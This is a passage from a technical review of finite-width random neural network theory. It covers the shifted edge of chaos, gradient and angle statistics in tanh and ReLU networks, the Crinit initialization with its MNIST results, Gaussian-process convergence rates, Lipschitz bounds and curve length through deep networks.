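To test the formula for the shift, Caesar located the weight variance at which the measured drift changes sign, for widths from 16 to 1024. The measurements agreed with the formula within statistical error from width 256 upwards. At width 64 and σ_b² = 0.05, the measured shift was 0.14, compared with 0.12 from the formula. The gap shrinks as the width grows, as expected from the terms of order 1/N² that the formula leaves out.

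A single randomly drawn network on the finite-width edge still does not preserve distances, because the logarithm of the squared distance follows a random walk that has variance even without drift. For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, the standard deviation of this logarithm is about 2.4 after 96 layers of width 64. For a random walk without drift, the probability that a distance that has grown above its initial value stays above it for at least n layers falls as 1/√n. The simulations followed this law, with a somewhat larger constant than independent steps would give.

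The scatter also limits how accurately one can infer the similarity of two inputs from their vectors deep in the network. In the measurements behind the compression rule, when compression was weak, the estimated information per pair of inputs depended only on N/L and was fitted well by ½ log₂(1 + 1.2N/L). This formula gives about 0.8 bits at 40 layers and width 64. ReLU networks of the same size transmitted 0.36 bits.

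### Gradients follow the same walk

A small difference v between two inputs' first-layer pre-activations becomes Jv in the last layer, where J is a product of weight matrices and slopes of the activation function. Backpropagation multiplies a gradient u at the last layer by the transpose Jᵀ. J and Jᵀ have the same singular values, the factors by which they stretch vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. So if u and v point in random directions, ‖Jv‖²/‖v‖² and ‖Jᵀu‖²/‖u‖² have exactly the same distribution, at any width and for any distribution of the weights. Caesar's argument does not rely on the usual assumption that the backward weights are independent of the forward weights.

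The same drift and shift therefore apply to gradients. In tanh networks of width 64 with σ_b² = 0.05, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 0.08 times its value at the output on the mean-field edge and 0.83 times on the finite-width edge. The mean on the mean-field edge was 1.6, twenty times the median, because a few networks had very large gradients. The gradient of a real loss depends on the network's output, so its direction is not strictly random. With the cross-entropy loss on MNIST images, Caesar obtained medians of 0.076 and 0.81, respectively.

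### The dispute over the shift

Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether the edge of chaos moves at order 1/N. According to Caesar, 2025 simulations by Tamai and colleagues and by Vock and Meisel place the transition at a weight variance above the mean-field value, with a gap that narrows as the networks get wider. Calculations that expand averages over networks in powers of depth divided by width give no shift.

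One such calculation is by Grosvenor and Jefferson (2022), in *The edge of chaos*, who describe random networks with the methods of quantum field theory. They treat depth as a continuous time with total length T, and let the activity of each neuron decay at a rate γ. For a linear network they compute how strongly the activity at one depth correlates with the activity at another. For slow fluctuations and infinite width the result is proportional to 1/A, with A = γ² − σ_w², and the critical point is where it diverges, at σ_w² = γ². With the first finite-width correction it becomes

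(1/A)·(1 + δ/A), with δ = γσ_w²T/(2N).

A first-order calculation cannot determine whether finite width moves the critical point. Both terms diverge at A = 0, which would leave the critical point unchanged, but they are also the first two terms of the series for 1/(A − δ), which diverges at A = δ and so at a smaller σ_w². Grosvenor and Jefferson write that the unchanged critical point "should however be regarded with skepticism", because their expansion breaks down there.

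Terin (2025), in *Gauge-covariant stochastic neural fields*, reaches the same conclusion with a related field theory, provided that the first correction does not affect the perturbation that becomes unstable first. Terin adds that higher orders may shift the critical point. For the linear model, Terin's correction has the same formula as the one above. It contains 1/A² and diverges faster than the leading term at the mean-field critical point, although Terin calls it regular there.

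Terin also simulated tanh and ReLU networks with 40 layers of 200 neurons and no biases, and found that small perturbations began to grow close to the mean-field threshold. The measured exponent averages logarithms, so it describes the typical growth of a perturbation. By Caesar's theory, the threshold at this width should be 2.025 instead of 2 for ReLU, and near 1.15 instead of 1 for tanh. Between the two thresholds, the distance changes by about 1% per layer or less, which is hard to see over 40 layers, so the simulation is weak evidence for or against the shift.

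### Typical and mean distances

Caesar explains the disagreement by the difference between the typical and mean values of D. If ln D is approximately Gaussian after many layers, the mean of D on the mean-field edge changes at a rate of (a₁ + ½b₁)/N per layer, while the typical value changes at a₁/N. For linear and ReLU networks, a₁ + ½b₁ is exactly zero because each layer multiplies D by an independent factor with mean 1. For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05 it is +0.32, so the mean distance grows slightly on the mean-field edge while the typical distance shrinks.

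This gives two critical points on opposite sides of the mean-field one. The weight variance that preserves the mean is about 1.5/N below the mean-field edge, found by dividing 0.32 by the derivative of ln χ₁. The variance that preserves the typical distance is 7.9/N above the edge. At width 64, these variances are roughly 1.74 and 1.88, compared with the mean-field value of 1.76.

Caesar also explains why the expansions show no shift. A shift of order 1/N multiplies the mean distance after l layers by a factor e^(cl/N), whose expansion starts with 1 + cl/N. At a fixed depth, the shift therefore looks like an ordinary correction of relative size l/N. The higher terms matter only when the depth is comparable to the width, and then one has to sum the whole series.

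The measurements support the split between the two values. Along the mean-field edge, in every tanh setting with a width of at least 64, the mean of small distances grew at rates between 0.1/N and 0.8/N while the typical distance shrank. The Gaussian estimate of the growth rate was up to 50% too high at small q*, because rare networks largely determine the mean and the tail of the distribution is not exactly Gaussian. In a separate test with 1000 tanh networks of width 64 and 200 layers, the distance shrank for 93% of input pairs.

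This explanation alone does not account for a result from Tamai and colleagues, who fitted an extra decay, at a rate proportional to 1/N, to the mean of 1 − c. A growing mean would suggest the opposite sign. The results differ because their inputs start far apart. When Caesar sent two inputs with a correlation of 0.5 through tanh networks of width 16 and 64, the mean of 1 − c fell faster than mean-field theory predicts, and the typical value fell faster still. The mean of small distances grows only because a few networks enlarge them enormously. Larger distances have less room to grow because 1 − c cannot exceed 2, and compression slows their growth further, so rare networks can no longer keep the mean from falling.

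Grosvenor and Jefferson read a transition at σ_w² ≈ 1.55 off a figure in another paper, for width 784 and σ_b² = 0.05, where mean-field theory gives 1.76. That shift of −0.21 is about twenty times as large as the typical-value shift of 0.01 at this width and has the opposite sign. The mean-value shift is also negative but only about −0.002, so the discrepancy must have another cause, such as the way that paper located the transition.

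### Angles in ReLU networks

For ReLU networks without biases, a weight variance of σ_w² = 2e^(5/(2N)) keeps both the typical length and the typical small distance constant. But σ_w² does not affect the angle θ between two inputs, so no choice of σ_w² can stop the angle from shrinking.

Jakub and Nica derive how fast it shrinks. For small angles and wide layers, the average change in one layer is

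ln sin²θˡ⁺¹ ≈ ln sin²θˡ − (2/(3π)) θˡ − ρ(N),

where θˡ is the angle between the two output vectors φ(hˡ). The finite-width term is

ρ(N) = ln((N+5)/(N−1)) − 10N/(N+5)² + 6N/(N−1)²,

which equals 2/N up to terms of order 1/N². The variance of one step is about 8/N.

Both numbers follow from counting active neurons. The difference between two nearby vectors has a part along the signal and a part perpendicular to it, and only the perpendicular part changes the angle. About K = N/2 neurons are active, and these pass on both the signal and the difference unchanged. The squared signal is then proportional to a sum of K squared Gaussian numbers. The squared perpendicular part behaves like a sum of only K − 1 such squares, because the component that now lies along the signal has to be removed. The ratio of the squared perpendicular part to the squared signal therefore shrinks by a fraction of about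 1/K = 2/N. The logarithms of the two sums each have variance 2/K, which adds up to 4/K = 8/N. The number of active neurons varies from layer to layer, but this affects both sums equally and cancels in the ratio.

This argument is exact for vanishing angles, so we can use it to check the full formula for ρ. At width 256, the exact decrease per layer is 0.0079, and the formula gives 0.0093. At width 64, the exact decrease is 0.033, and the formula gives 0.053. The formula's error is of order 1/N², which is beyond the accuracy Jakub and Nica state, so 2/N is the better approximation at small widths.

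Without the term ρ, the rule gives the mean-field result θ ≈ 3π/l, or the 1/l² law for 1 − c. With ρ, the angle falls at least as fast as e^(−l/N). The mean-field term and ρ shrink the angle equally when θ = 3π/N, which the mean-field law reaches after about N layers. For perpendicular inputs to a network with 96 layers of width 64, the rule gives a typical final angle of roughly 0.03, compared with 0.09 in mean-field theory.

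Jakub and Nica simulated 5000 random networks of width 256, passing two inputs with an initial angle of 0.1 through each. After 30 layers the mean-field angle is 0.076, and the rule gives a typical angle of 0.068. The simulated average of ln sin²θ followed their prediction rather than the mean-field curve. The angle in one network commonly differs from the typical angle by a factor of about 1.5, which is more than the difference between the two predictions. Mean-field theory predicts no such spread. Applying a Gaussian law at each step gave a distribution that a statistical test could not distinguish from the simulated one at layer 1 or layer 30. They also simulated single layers of width 1024, using 10,000 networks and initial angles from 0.005 to 0.8, and compared the measured mean and variance of the step with their formulas.

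At σ_w² = 2e^(5/(2N)), the angle θ between two vectors can shrink while their typical distance stays constant, because the vectors can also differ in length. If their norms differ by a small fraction a, the squared distance is about q(θ² + a²). In every layer, a random part of the perpendicular difference becomes a difference in length, and a ReLU network without biases preserves the ratio of the two lengths once the vectors are parallel. Deep in the network, the vectors are nearly parallel and almost all the remaining distance is a difference in length. With tanh or erf, both lengths return to q*, so this part of the distance disappears.

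Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Network Degeneracy as an Indicator of Training Performance*, compared the predicted final angle with test accuracy for 45 ReLU architectures, each trained ten times for one epoch on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10. Smaller predicted angles were associated with lower accuracy. On MNIST, networks of width 50 reached 52% with 40 layers and 24% with 50 layers. This trend alone does not test the finite-width term, because the mean-field angle also shrinks with depth. However, the finite-width rule predicts different angles for networks of equal depth but different widths, while mean-field theory predicts the same angle for all of them.

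### Training from the finite-width edge

Caesar turned the theory into an initialization rule called Crinit. For tanh it chooses q* from the depth by the compression rule, and then sets

σ_w² = e^(−a₁/N)/P(q*) and σ_b² = q* − σ_w² E[φ²].

These variances put the network on the finite-width edge at the chosen steady length. If the computed σ_b² is negative, Crinit uses the zero-bias point instead. It also uses Caesar's separate weight variance for the first layer. For ReLU-type functions, Crinit uses a leaky ReLU whose slope for negative inputs depends on the depth. A larger slope makes the function closer to linear, so the angles shrink more slowly.

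The next table compares Crinit with the other rules by how many of each rule's hundred networks reached 85% training accuracy in Caesar's MNIST runs, at width 64 and depth 96. Each rule's learning rate was chosen from three options in a pilot run.

| Initialization | Test accuracy | Networks that reached 85% training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, σ_w² = 1 (LeCun's rule) | 0.713 ± 0.021 | 10 |
| tanh, mean-field edge of chaos | 0.893 ± 0.010 | 88 |
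| tanh, Crinit | 0.903 ± 0.006 | 91 |
| ReLU, σ_w² = 2 | 0.491 ± 0.011 | 0 |
| leaky ReLU, Crinit | 0.925 ± 0.001 | 79 |

The row for Crinit's leaky ReLU leaves out 21 networks that diverged during training. At a third of the learning rate none diverged, and the accuracy was 0.911.

Most of the gain over LeCun's rule comes from the steady length and the first layer, which the mean-field row shares with Crinit. The 1/N correction raises σ_w² from 1.24 to 1.31 and the accuracy by 0.009 ± 0.012, less than the error. Such a small gain is plausible given the size of the correction. On the mean-field edge at this steady length, the drift lowers the logarithm of the squared distance by about 1.8 over 96 layers, while the scatter between networks, which the correction does not reduce, has a standard deviation of about 2.3.

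With 32 layers the test was more precise, because the two networks in each of a thousand pairs shared their initial random numbers and training data order. Crinit reached an accuracy of 0.95146 and the mean-field edge 0.95140, equal within the error of 0.00016. Crinit needed 4% fewer steps to reach 85% training accuracy. At width 32 and 96 layers, where the correction is larger, Crinit did no better than the mean-field edge (0.660 against 0.684). The zero-bias point there has a steady length of 0.31, which compresses differences between inputs about twice as much as the rule allows. Applying the shift at a fixed bias variance also lost accuracy, because it raises q*, which increases the compression.

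On Fashion-MNIST, Caesar also tuned the weight variance of the standard rules by search. For tanh without biases, the best values were 1.19 and 1.41, on either side of the predicted 1.31 and above the mean-field value of 1. The search grid had no values between these two, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the shift than for its size. With Crinit's first-layer rule, the tuned networks matched Crinit at both depths. This rule makes the first-layer weights smaller. The size of a gradient step does not depend on the size of the weight, so each step changes these weights by a larger fraction.

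## From two inputs to all inputs at once

The bounds so far cover only finitely many inputs. For n inputs, the union bound adds ln n to the logarithm in the required width, which increases the width only a little even for 60,000 training images. But a network can take any vector as input, and the union bound gives no guarantee for infinitely many inputs.

The first layer shows that the union bound is not the only cause. With σ_w² = 1 and no biases, the layer multiplies the length of a fixed input by an average of N squared standard Gaussian numbers. At width 1000, this factor has mean 1 and standard deviation 4.5%, and it exceeds 3 with probability below 10⁻¹⁹⁰. Over all input vectors with N₀ components, random matrix theory gives a largest factor of about (1 + √(N₀/N))² and a smallest of about (1 − √(N₀/N))². For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, these factors are 3.5 and 0.013 at the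 same width. Nearly every such network therefore more than triples the length of some inputs, although it almost never does this to an input chosen before the weights.

### A grid of inputs

The standard remedy is to control a finite grid of inputs and then show that the network cannot change much between grid points. Suppose the inputs have a mean square of at most 1, and we want every input to lie within a root-mean-square distance r of some grid point. If the grid points are at least r apart, the balls of radius r/2 around them do not overlap, and they all fit in a ball of radius 1 + r/2. Comparing volumes gives at most (1 + 2/r)^N₀ grid points, which is at most (3/r)^N₀ for r ≤ 1.

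In the union bound, ln(2L/δ) then becomes

ln(2L/δ) + N₀ ln(3/r).

For 100 layers, δ = 0.01 and r = 0.01, this is 9.9 + 5.7N₀. With two input components it is about 21, so the same error per layer requires twice the width. With 784 components it is about 4,480, which requires 450 times the width. The required width grows in proportion to the input dimension.

To cover the inputs between grid points, let Λ be the Lipschitz constant of the network up to some layer, with distances measured per component as for the lengths. By the triangle inequality, √q at any input differs by at most Λr from its value at the nearest grid point, so r has to be small compared with 1/Λ. A crude bound on Λ is enough here. An N × N Gaussian weight matrix stretches vectors by a factor of at most about 2σ_w, and ReLU and tanh do not increase distances, so Λ is at most about (2σ_w)^L if N₀ ≤ N. For ReLU with σ_w² =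 2 and 100 layers, this bound gives ln Λ = 104. Dividing r by Λ raises the 5.7 per input component to 110, which increases the required width by another factor of 19.

Only the dimension of the set of inputs determines how the number of grid points scales with r. If all inputs of interest lie on a curve, this number is proportional to 1/r, however many components each input has.

Two inputs much closer together than r can have the same nearest grid point, so a grid does not control the relative error in the distance between them. Controlling that error requires a bound on the derivative of the network at all inputs.

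### The network as a random function

A network with random weights computes a random function of its input. Hanin proved in 2021 that, as all hidden widths go to infinity, this whole function converges to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite list of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The theorem holds on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The hidden widths can grow in any proportion to each other, while the depth and the input and output dimensions stay fixed. The activation function must have a derivative almost everywhere that grows at most like a power of |h|. In the limit, the covariance of an output neuron's values at two inputs is the mean-field value of q₁₂.

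Convergence at every finite list of inputs does not guarantee convergence of the whole function. For example, a function on the interval from 0 to 1 could be zero except for a spike of height 1 and width 1/N at a random place. As N grows, the probability that it is zero at any fixed list of inputs approaches 1, but its maximum is always 1. To exclude such spikes, Hanin uses a uniform Lipschitz estimate. For every ε > 0, there must be a constant C, independent of width, such that with probability at least 1 − ε the output never exceeds C and changes by at most C|x − x′| between any two inputs x and x′. The values on a fine grid then closely determine the whole function.

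The proof of this estimate uses chaining, which replaces the single grid with a sequence of grids of spacing 1, ½, ¼ and so on. One reaches any input by stepping from each grid to the next finer one. Steps at level k have a length of about 2^(−k), and there are at most 2^(ckN₀) of them, for some constant c. Very large random changes are rare enough that the largest change at each level shrinks as the steps get shorter, even though there are more of them, and the sum over all levels stays bounded. In later layers the vectors have N components, but they are still the image of an N₀-dimensional set under a Lipschitz map, so the grids need not get larger. The proof handles one layer at a time, and the layers' constants multiply, so C can grow exponentially with depth, but it is still a constant when the depth is fixed.

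The lemma for a single layer is too strong as stated. It assumes that for any Lipschitz image of the input set, the directions between points also form a low-dimensional set. This fails for a curve that runs a distance 1/N along each of N coordinate axes in turn. A neuron with standard Gaussian weights stretches one of these pieces by the largest of its N weights, which grows like √(2 ln N), so no Lipschitz constant works for all widths. The theorem still holds because it only needs the outputs for inputs x and x′ to differ by at most a constant times |x − x′|^α for some α < 1, and chaining gives this directly from moment bounds on single pairs.

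### How fast the output becomes Gaussian

Hanin's theorem does not give a rate of convergence. Later work measures the gap between a network's output and a Gaussian vector with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square difference between the two over all ways of drawing them jointly.

For one input, a simple coupling shows how fast the output approaches its mean-field counterpart as the width N grows. The output is √Q times a standard Gaussian number g, and its counterpart is √q̄ times such a number, where q̄ is the mean-field value of Q. If both use the same g, their root-mean-square difference is about the standard deviation of Q divided by 2√q̄, which is of order 1/√N. In the erf network with σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0.1, this difference is 0.012 at width 1000, or about 1% of the typical output.

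Basteri and Trevisan (2024) proved a bound of order 1/√N for any finite list of inputs, any fixed depth and Lipschitz activation functions. Apollonio, De Canditiis and colleagues (2023), in *Normal Approximation of Random Gaussian Neural Networks*, proved a bound of the same order on the convex distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same convex region. Their theorems also allow some non-Lipschitz activation functions.

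The 1/√N rate can sometimes be improved. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) includes a survey table with two results, by Trevisan and by Celli and Peccati, that give a rate of 1/N when the limiting covariance matrix is invertible. For one input, the faster rate arises because the output is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances Q, and the effects of Q being above or below q̄ nearly cancel. The remaining error comes from the variance of Q and the shift of its mean, both of order 1/N.

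The constants in these rates depend on depth. In a ReLU network with 100 layers of 1000 neurons, the standard deviation of Q is about 80% of its mean, so the output is visibly not Gaussian.

The constants in these bounds also depend on the number of inputs, n. Under a condition that they verify for polynomial activation functions, Wiederhold and colleagues show that Basteri and Trevisan's constant grows at most like √n. The bound is then of order √(n/N), where N is the number of neurons per layer, so it is informative only if N is larger than n. It does not cover the network's behavior between the inputs.

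Bounds for the whole function do not depend on n, but they shrink slowly as width grows. Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2025) prove a rate of N^(−1/8), so halving the bound takes 256 times the width. Their result holds over a full ball of inputs for smooth activation functions and any fixed depth, and it also covers the network's derivatives. For Lipschitz activation functions and inputs on a sphere in d dimensions, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023) prove a rate slightly worse than N^(−1/(8d−2)) for one hidden layer. At d = 3 the exponent is 1/22, and halving the bound takes over four million times the width. The actual error may fall much faster than these proofs guarantee.

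Wiederhold and colleagues obtain a 1/√N rate for the largest error over any closed and bounded set of inputs, but only for networks with one hidden layer and a polynomial activation function. They start from the bound for n inputs and measure the error per input, which removes the factor √n. The number of inputs can then increase until they fill the set. Such a network is a polynomial in the input, with the same number of coefficients at every width. It therefore cannot have a narrow spike, and a small mean-square error forces a small maximum error. ReLU and tanh networks lack this property.

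### The probability of a large deviation

Macci and colleagues ask how likely an error of fixed size is, which a typical wide network does not make. Their theorem of January 2026 assumes a fixed depth, Lipschitz activation functions, Gaussian weights with σ_w² = 1 and no biases. All hidden widths must grow at least in proportion to a number N. For a finite list of inputs, let V be the matrix of the averages (1/N) Σᵢ φ(hᵢ(a)) φ(hᵢ(b)) in one layer. The probability that V is near some matrix v is then roughly

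e^(−N·I(v)),

where the rate I(v) is zero only at the mean-field value. With equal widths, the rate in layer l follows from the rate in the layer before:

Iˡ(v) = min over u of [J(v|u) + Iˡ⁻¹(u)].

Here J(v|u) is the single-layer rate, given by Cramér's theorem, for the averages to equal v when the previous layer's averages are u. The minimum corresponds to the most likely way to divide a deviation among the layers.

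Depth therefore makes large deviations much more likely. A single ReLU layer doubles the length relative to its expectation with probability about e^(−0.065N). With ten layers, each needs to contribute a factor of only 2^(1/10) ≈ 1.07, and the probability is about e^(−0.005N). At width 1000, the exponent drops from 65 to 5. The theorem gives only this leading exponent, but the log-normal law estimates the ten-layer probability itself at about 0.07%. For many layers, the exponent is close to N(ln 2)²/(10L). It depends on N/L, like the scatter of the lengths, so the probability is exponentially small in the width only while the depth stays fixed.

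The theorem covers the output as a whole function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. It concerns outputs of order √N, far larger than the usual order 1. Unusually large weights in the last layer or a large Q from earlier layers can produce such an output. At one input, the rate for an output of z√N is the minimum over v of z²/(2v) + I(v), which corresponds to the most likely combination of the two.

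Going from finitely many inputs to all of them again requires chaining. Macci and colleagues divide the outputs by √N and consider the difference between these rescaled outputs at two inputs. The N-th root of the N-th moment of this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the inputs. A grid with spacing 2^(−i) has about 2^(iN₀) neighbouring pairs, and a union bound over them multiplies the N-th root by only 2^(iN₀/N). To show that the rescaled outputs at x and x′ differ by at most a constant times |x − x′|^α, the argument works only if N > N₀/(1 − α). For α = ½, the width N must exceed twice the input dimension N₀.

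### The most stretched pair

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it stretches the distance between any two inputs, and it depends on the derivative at all inputs. *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) studies ReLU networks with one output. The weights have variance 2/N in every hidden layer, including the first, and variance 1 in the output layer. At a fixed input, each of the N₀ components of the gradient then has variance 1.

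Two nearby inputs chosen in advance differ in a direction unrelated to the gradient, so their outputs differ by about as much as the inputs do. If the difference points along the gradient, the output changes √N₀ times as much (28 times for MNIST). In the initialization of Kaiming He and colleagues, both output changes are smaller by a factor of about √N₀, so their ratio is the same.

This ratio explains why small, deliberately chosen perturbations can change a network's output so much. Changing each of 784 pixels by ε changes the output by about 28ε if the signs are random, but by about 626ε if each sign matches that of the corresponding gradient component.

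The Lipschitz constant also takes the maximum over all inputs. For one hidden layer this costs only a constant factor, since Geuchen and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds proportional to √N₀ for almost any width and any biases. Deeper networks are harder. A ReLU network is linear on each region of inputs that activate the same neurons, so it has finitely many gradients, and one can take a union over the regions in place of a grid. The resulting upper bound is

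C · (3√2)^L · √(ln(eN/(N₀+1))) · √N₀,

while the lower bound stays at √N₀/4. At ten layers the factor (3√2)^L is about 1.9 million.

That exponential growth comes from the proof. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, show that without biases the Lipschitz constant is of order

√(N₀ ln(eL)),

with upper and lower bounds that differ only by a constant factor. Going from one layer to 100 therefore raises it by a factor of about 2.4, up to that constant. The required width is of order N₀L⁶ ln(eL), which for ten layers and 784 inputs is already more than 10⁹ neurons per layer before the constant.

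The logarithm can be explained by roughly counting the regions of input space whose gradients are nearly independent. In mean-field theory, the gradients at two inputs an angle θ apart have a correlation of about (1 + θL/(3π))^(−3), which falls to 1/8 at θ = 3π/L. The sphere of input directions therefore contains of order L^N₀ such regions. The largest of M independent standard Gaussian numbers is about √(2 ln M), and setting M ~ L^N₀ gives √(N₀ ln L) up to a constant.

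When the biases are drawn from a fixed symmetric distribution such as a Gaussian, the lower bound of Dirksen and colleagues still holds, but their upper bound rises to the order of √N₀(√L + √(ln N)). The growth with depth in this case is therefore between √(ln L) and √L, but the exact rate is not known.

The last hidden layer has a better worst case than a single output. Dirksen and colleagues prove that for sufficiently large widths the map from the input to that layer has a Lipschitz constant of order 1, so the distance between any two inputs grows by at most a constant factor. A single output is most sensitive to changes along its gradient, whereas a layer with many more neurons than input components averages over so many weight vectors that no input direction stands out, as in the first layer above when N₀/N is small.

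For tanh, Dick, Feischl and Zehetgruber (2026), in *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random Tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube*, take hidden weights with σ_w² = 1, any fixed biases, and inputs with components between 0 and 1. With high probability the Lipschitz constant is at most a constant times √N₀ at every depth, if the width is at least of order

L³N₀²(1 + ln N₀),

plus a smaller term for the failure probability. In mean-field theory no distance grows at this weight variance. Their theorem extends this to all pairs in one finite network, up to a constant factor.

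The direct argument multiplies the largest stretching factors of the weight matrices, about 2 each, which gives a bound of 2^L. Dick and colleagues instead put a finite grid on the directions in which the previous layers can move the vector when the input changes. Each new weight matrix is independent of these directions, so it stretches all of them by at most a factor of about 1 + 1/L if the layer is wide enough. Over L layers these factors multiply to at most e. Their bound on higher derivatives does depend on depth, and can grow like L^(k−1) for a mixed derivative with respect to k different input components.

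### Curves through a random network

A curve's length stretches by an amount between that of a typical pair of inputs and that of the worst pair, because it adds up the stretching at every point. Length here means the distance travelled along the curve. As a point moves along the curve, its image in each layer moves too, and in mean-field theory the mean-square speed of the image grows by a factor of χ₁ per layer. The length of the curve then grows by a factor of √χ₁ per layer.

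Poole and colleagues sent a circle through tanh networks with σ_b = 0.3 and different weight variances, choosing its radius so that every point had the steady length q*. They projected the circle's images at layers 5 and 10 onto three dimensions, and at large weight variance these looked increasingly tangled. Their theory for the growth of length and curvature matched simulations with 1000 neurons per layer. In the chaotic erf network with χ₁ = 1.118, a curve becomes about 260 times as long after a hundred layers. The curve has to fold, because every point has length q* and so no two points can be further apart than 2√q*. It stays connected at any finite depth, even though in mean-field theory the distance between any fixed pair of points approaches the same value as depth grows.

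A curve can grow longer without folding, as when a linear network with large weights stretches a short straight line into a long one. Poole and colleagues therefore also measured how much the curve's direction turns, and this too grows exponentially in the chaotic phase.

ReLU networks at σ_w² = 2 have χ₁ = 1, and their curves do not get longer. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, prove that L hidden layers of width N multiply the expected length by about

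√(N_out/N₀) · exp(−5L/(8N)),

where N_out is the number of outputs, up to a constant close to 1 that depends only on N_out. The formula holds for any smooth curve and any Gaussian biases. At each point, the squared speed is a product of independent factors with mean 1 and variance 5/N, the same factors as in the random walk of the length q. The speed itself is the square root. Since √(1+ε) ≈ 1 + ε/2 − ε²/8, each layer lowers its mean by 5/(8N). Averages add along the curve however strongly the points depend on each other, so the expected length changes by the same factor. With 50 layers of 100 neurons this is 0.73, and with 1000 neurons 0.97.

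The variance of the length is at most N_out/N₀ at any depth. Hanin and colleagues tested the formula on a straight segment in networks with five inputs and five outputs, drawing 500 networks per architecture. The average lengths closely followed the prediction and fell faster in narrower networks.

An earlier paper had reported exponential growth for ReLU networks as well. Its lower bound on the expected length contained the factor

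(σ_w √N / (2√N + 1))^L,

but the final statement omitted the 2, an error that a later paper repeated. At σ_w² = 2 and large width, the correct base is about 0.71, so the bound allows the length to shrink. Without the 2 the base is 1.41, and the length appears to explode. Exponential growth does occur for larger weights, because multiplying all weights and biases of a ReLU network by c multiplies its output by c for every layer.

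Curves fold in a ReLU network too, because distant points move closer together while the curve's length is preserved. For example, a quarter circle between two perpendicular vectors of length q is 1.57√q long, and its ends are 1.41√q apart. After three layers of a wide network without biases, the ends are 0.89√q apart, and after 100 layers they are 0.085√q apart, but the expected length of the arc is still close to 1.57√q.

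Surfaces and higher-dimensional volumes shrink because tangent directions that start out perpendicular also become more parallel. For a k-dimensional set of inputs to a network with as many outputs as inputs, Hanin and colleagues bound the square of the mean volume factor by exp(−k(k−1)L/(2N)). With 50 layers of 100 neurons, a surface keeps on average at most 78% of its area, and a ten-dimensional set keeps at most about 0.001% of its volume.

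## How other weights and layer types change the error

So far, every layer has had its own independent Gaussian weights and has passed its output directly to the next layer. Real networks often differ. Some differences change only the fluctuations around the mean-field map, while others also change the map.

### Orthogonal weights

An orthogonal matrix is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. A weight matrix equal to σ_w times an orthogonal matrix multiplies the squared length of every vector by exactly σ_w² and preserves all angles. A Gaussian weight matrix does this only on average. The mean-field maps depend only on averages, so the maps and the edge of chaos are the same for both kinds of weights.

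Let h be a neuron's pre-activation and δ the difference between two inputs at that neuron. Orthogonal weights make the fluctuations smaller because, given the previous layer, they fix the layer averages of h², hδ and δ². Caesar therefore takes each function whose layer average matters, subtracts its best approximation by a combination of h², hδ and δ², and uses the variance of the remainder.

A linear orthogonal network without biases has no length fluctuations, so it follows mean-field theory exactly at any width. For ReLU, φ(h)² = ½h² + ½h² sign(h). With orthogonal weights, only the sum of the second term over the layer fluctuates, which lowers the relative variance per layer from 5/N to 3/N.

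With saturating functions, the improvement is larger when the vectors are short. In tanh networks with steady length q* = 0.15, the variance each layer adds to the logarithm of a small distance falls from 3.6/N to a measured 0.26/N. At q* = 1, it falls only from 4.6/N to 2.0/N.

The drift of small distances shrinks too. For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, Caesar's theory gives a₁, the coefficient of the 1/N drift, as −0.51 instead of −1.68. That alone would make the shift of the edge of chaos 3.3 times smaller. The measured shift is about four times smaller, because the measurements lie 13 to 18% below the theory. Caesar could not find the cause of this gap. The theory neglects that a single pre-activation is not exactly Gaussian under orthogonal weights. Random biases still add a little noise to the length.

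On MNIST, the lower noise of orthogonal weights helped training far more than the 1/N correction to the weight variance did. Caesar's tanh networks of width 64 with 96 layers and σ_w² = 1 reached 94.3% accuracy with orthogonal weights and 71% with Gaussian ones. On the mean-field edge of chaos, orthogonal weights gave 95.5% and Gaussian weights 89%. Moving the orthogonal networks to the finite-width edge changed their accuracy by less than the margin of error.

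### Weights that are not Gaussian

For independent weights, the mean-field maps depend only on the variance of the weights, provided that the first layer is Gaussian. At finite width the shape of the distribution matters as well. Each pre-activation is a sum of N terms, so it is close to Gaussian, but its fourth moment is slightly off. The excess kurtosis of a variable is its fourth moment divided by its squared variance, minus 3, and is zero for a Gaussian. If the weights have excess kurtosis γ₂, a pre-activation without bias has

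γ₂ · E[φ⁴] / (N E[φ²]²).

Uniformly distributed weights have γ₂ = −6/5. In a nearly linear network of width 64, their pre-activations then have an excess kurtosis of −0.056.

This correction is of order 1/N, like the drift of small distances. According to Caesar, it adds a term proportional to γ₂ to a₁ when the activation function is nonlinear, but he has not calculated the term for tanh. The shifts of the edge of chaos given earlier therefore apply only to Gaussian weights. In a linear network the extra term is of order 1/N², and a₁ stays at −1.

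Hanin's theorem on convergence to a Gaussian process also covers non-Gaussian weights. In *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026) prove a convergence rate for such weights, with a single input and fixed depth. Weights after the first layer can have any distribution with mean zero, the right variance and a finite third moment, although one step of the proof also uses the fourth moment. The biases are Gaussian, and φ and its first three derivatives must be bounded, which allows tanh but excludes ReLU.

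When all hidden layers have the same width N, their bound on the 2-Wasserstein distance between the output and its Gaussian limit falls as N^(−1/8). The paper's introduction gives N^(−1/4), which does not match the theorem. They prove a faster rate, 1/√N, for the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Without biases, the 2-Wasserstein bound still holds, but it requires φ to have 3·2^(L−1) bounded derivatives, which is 1,536 for ten hidden layers.

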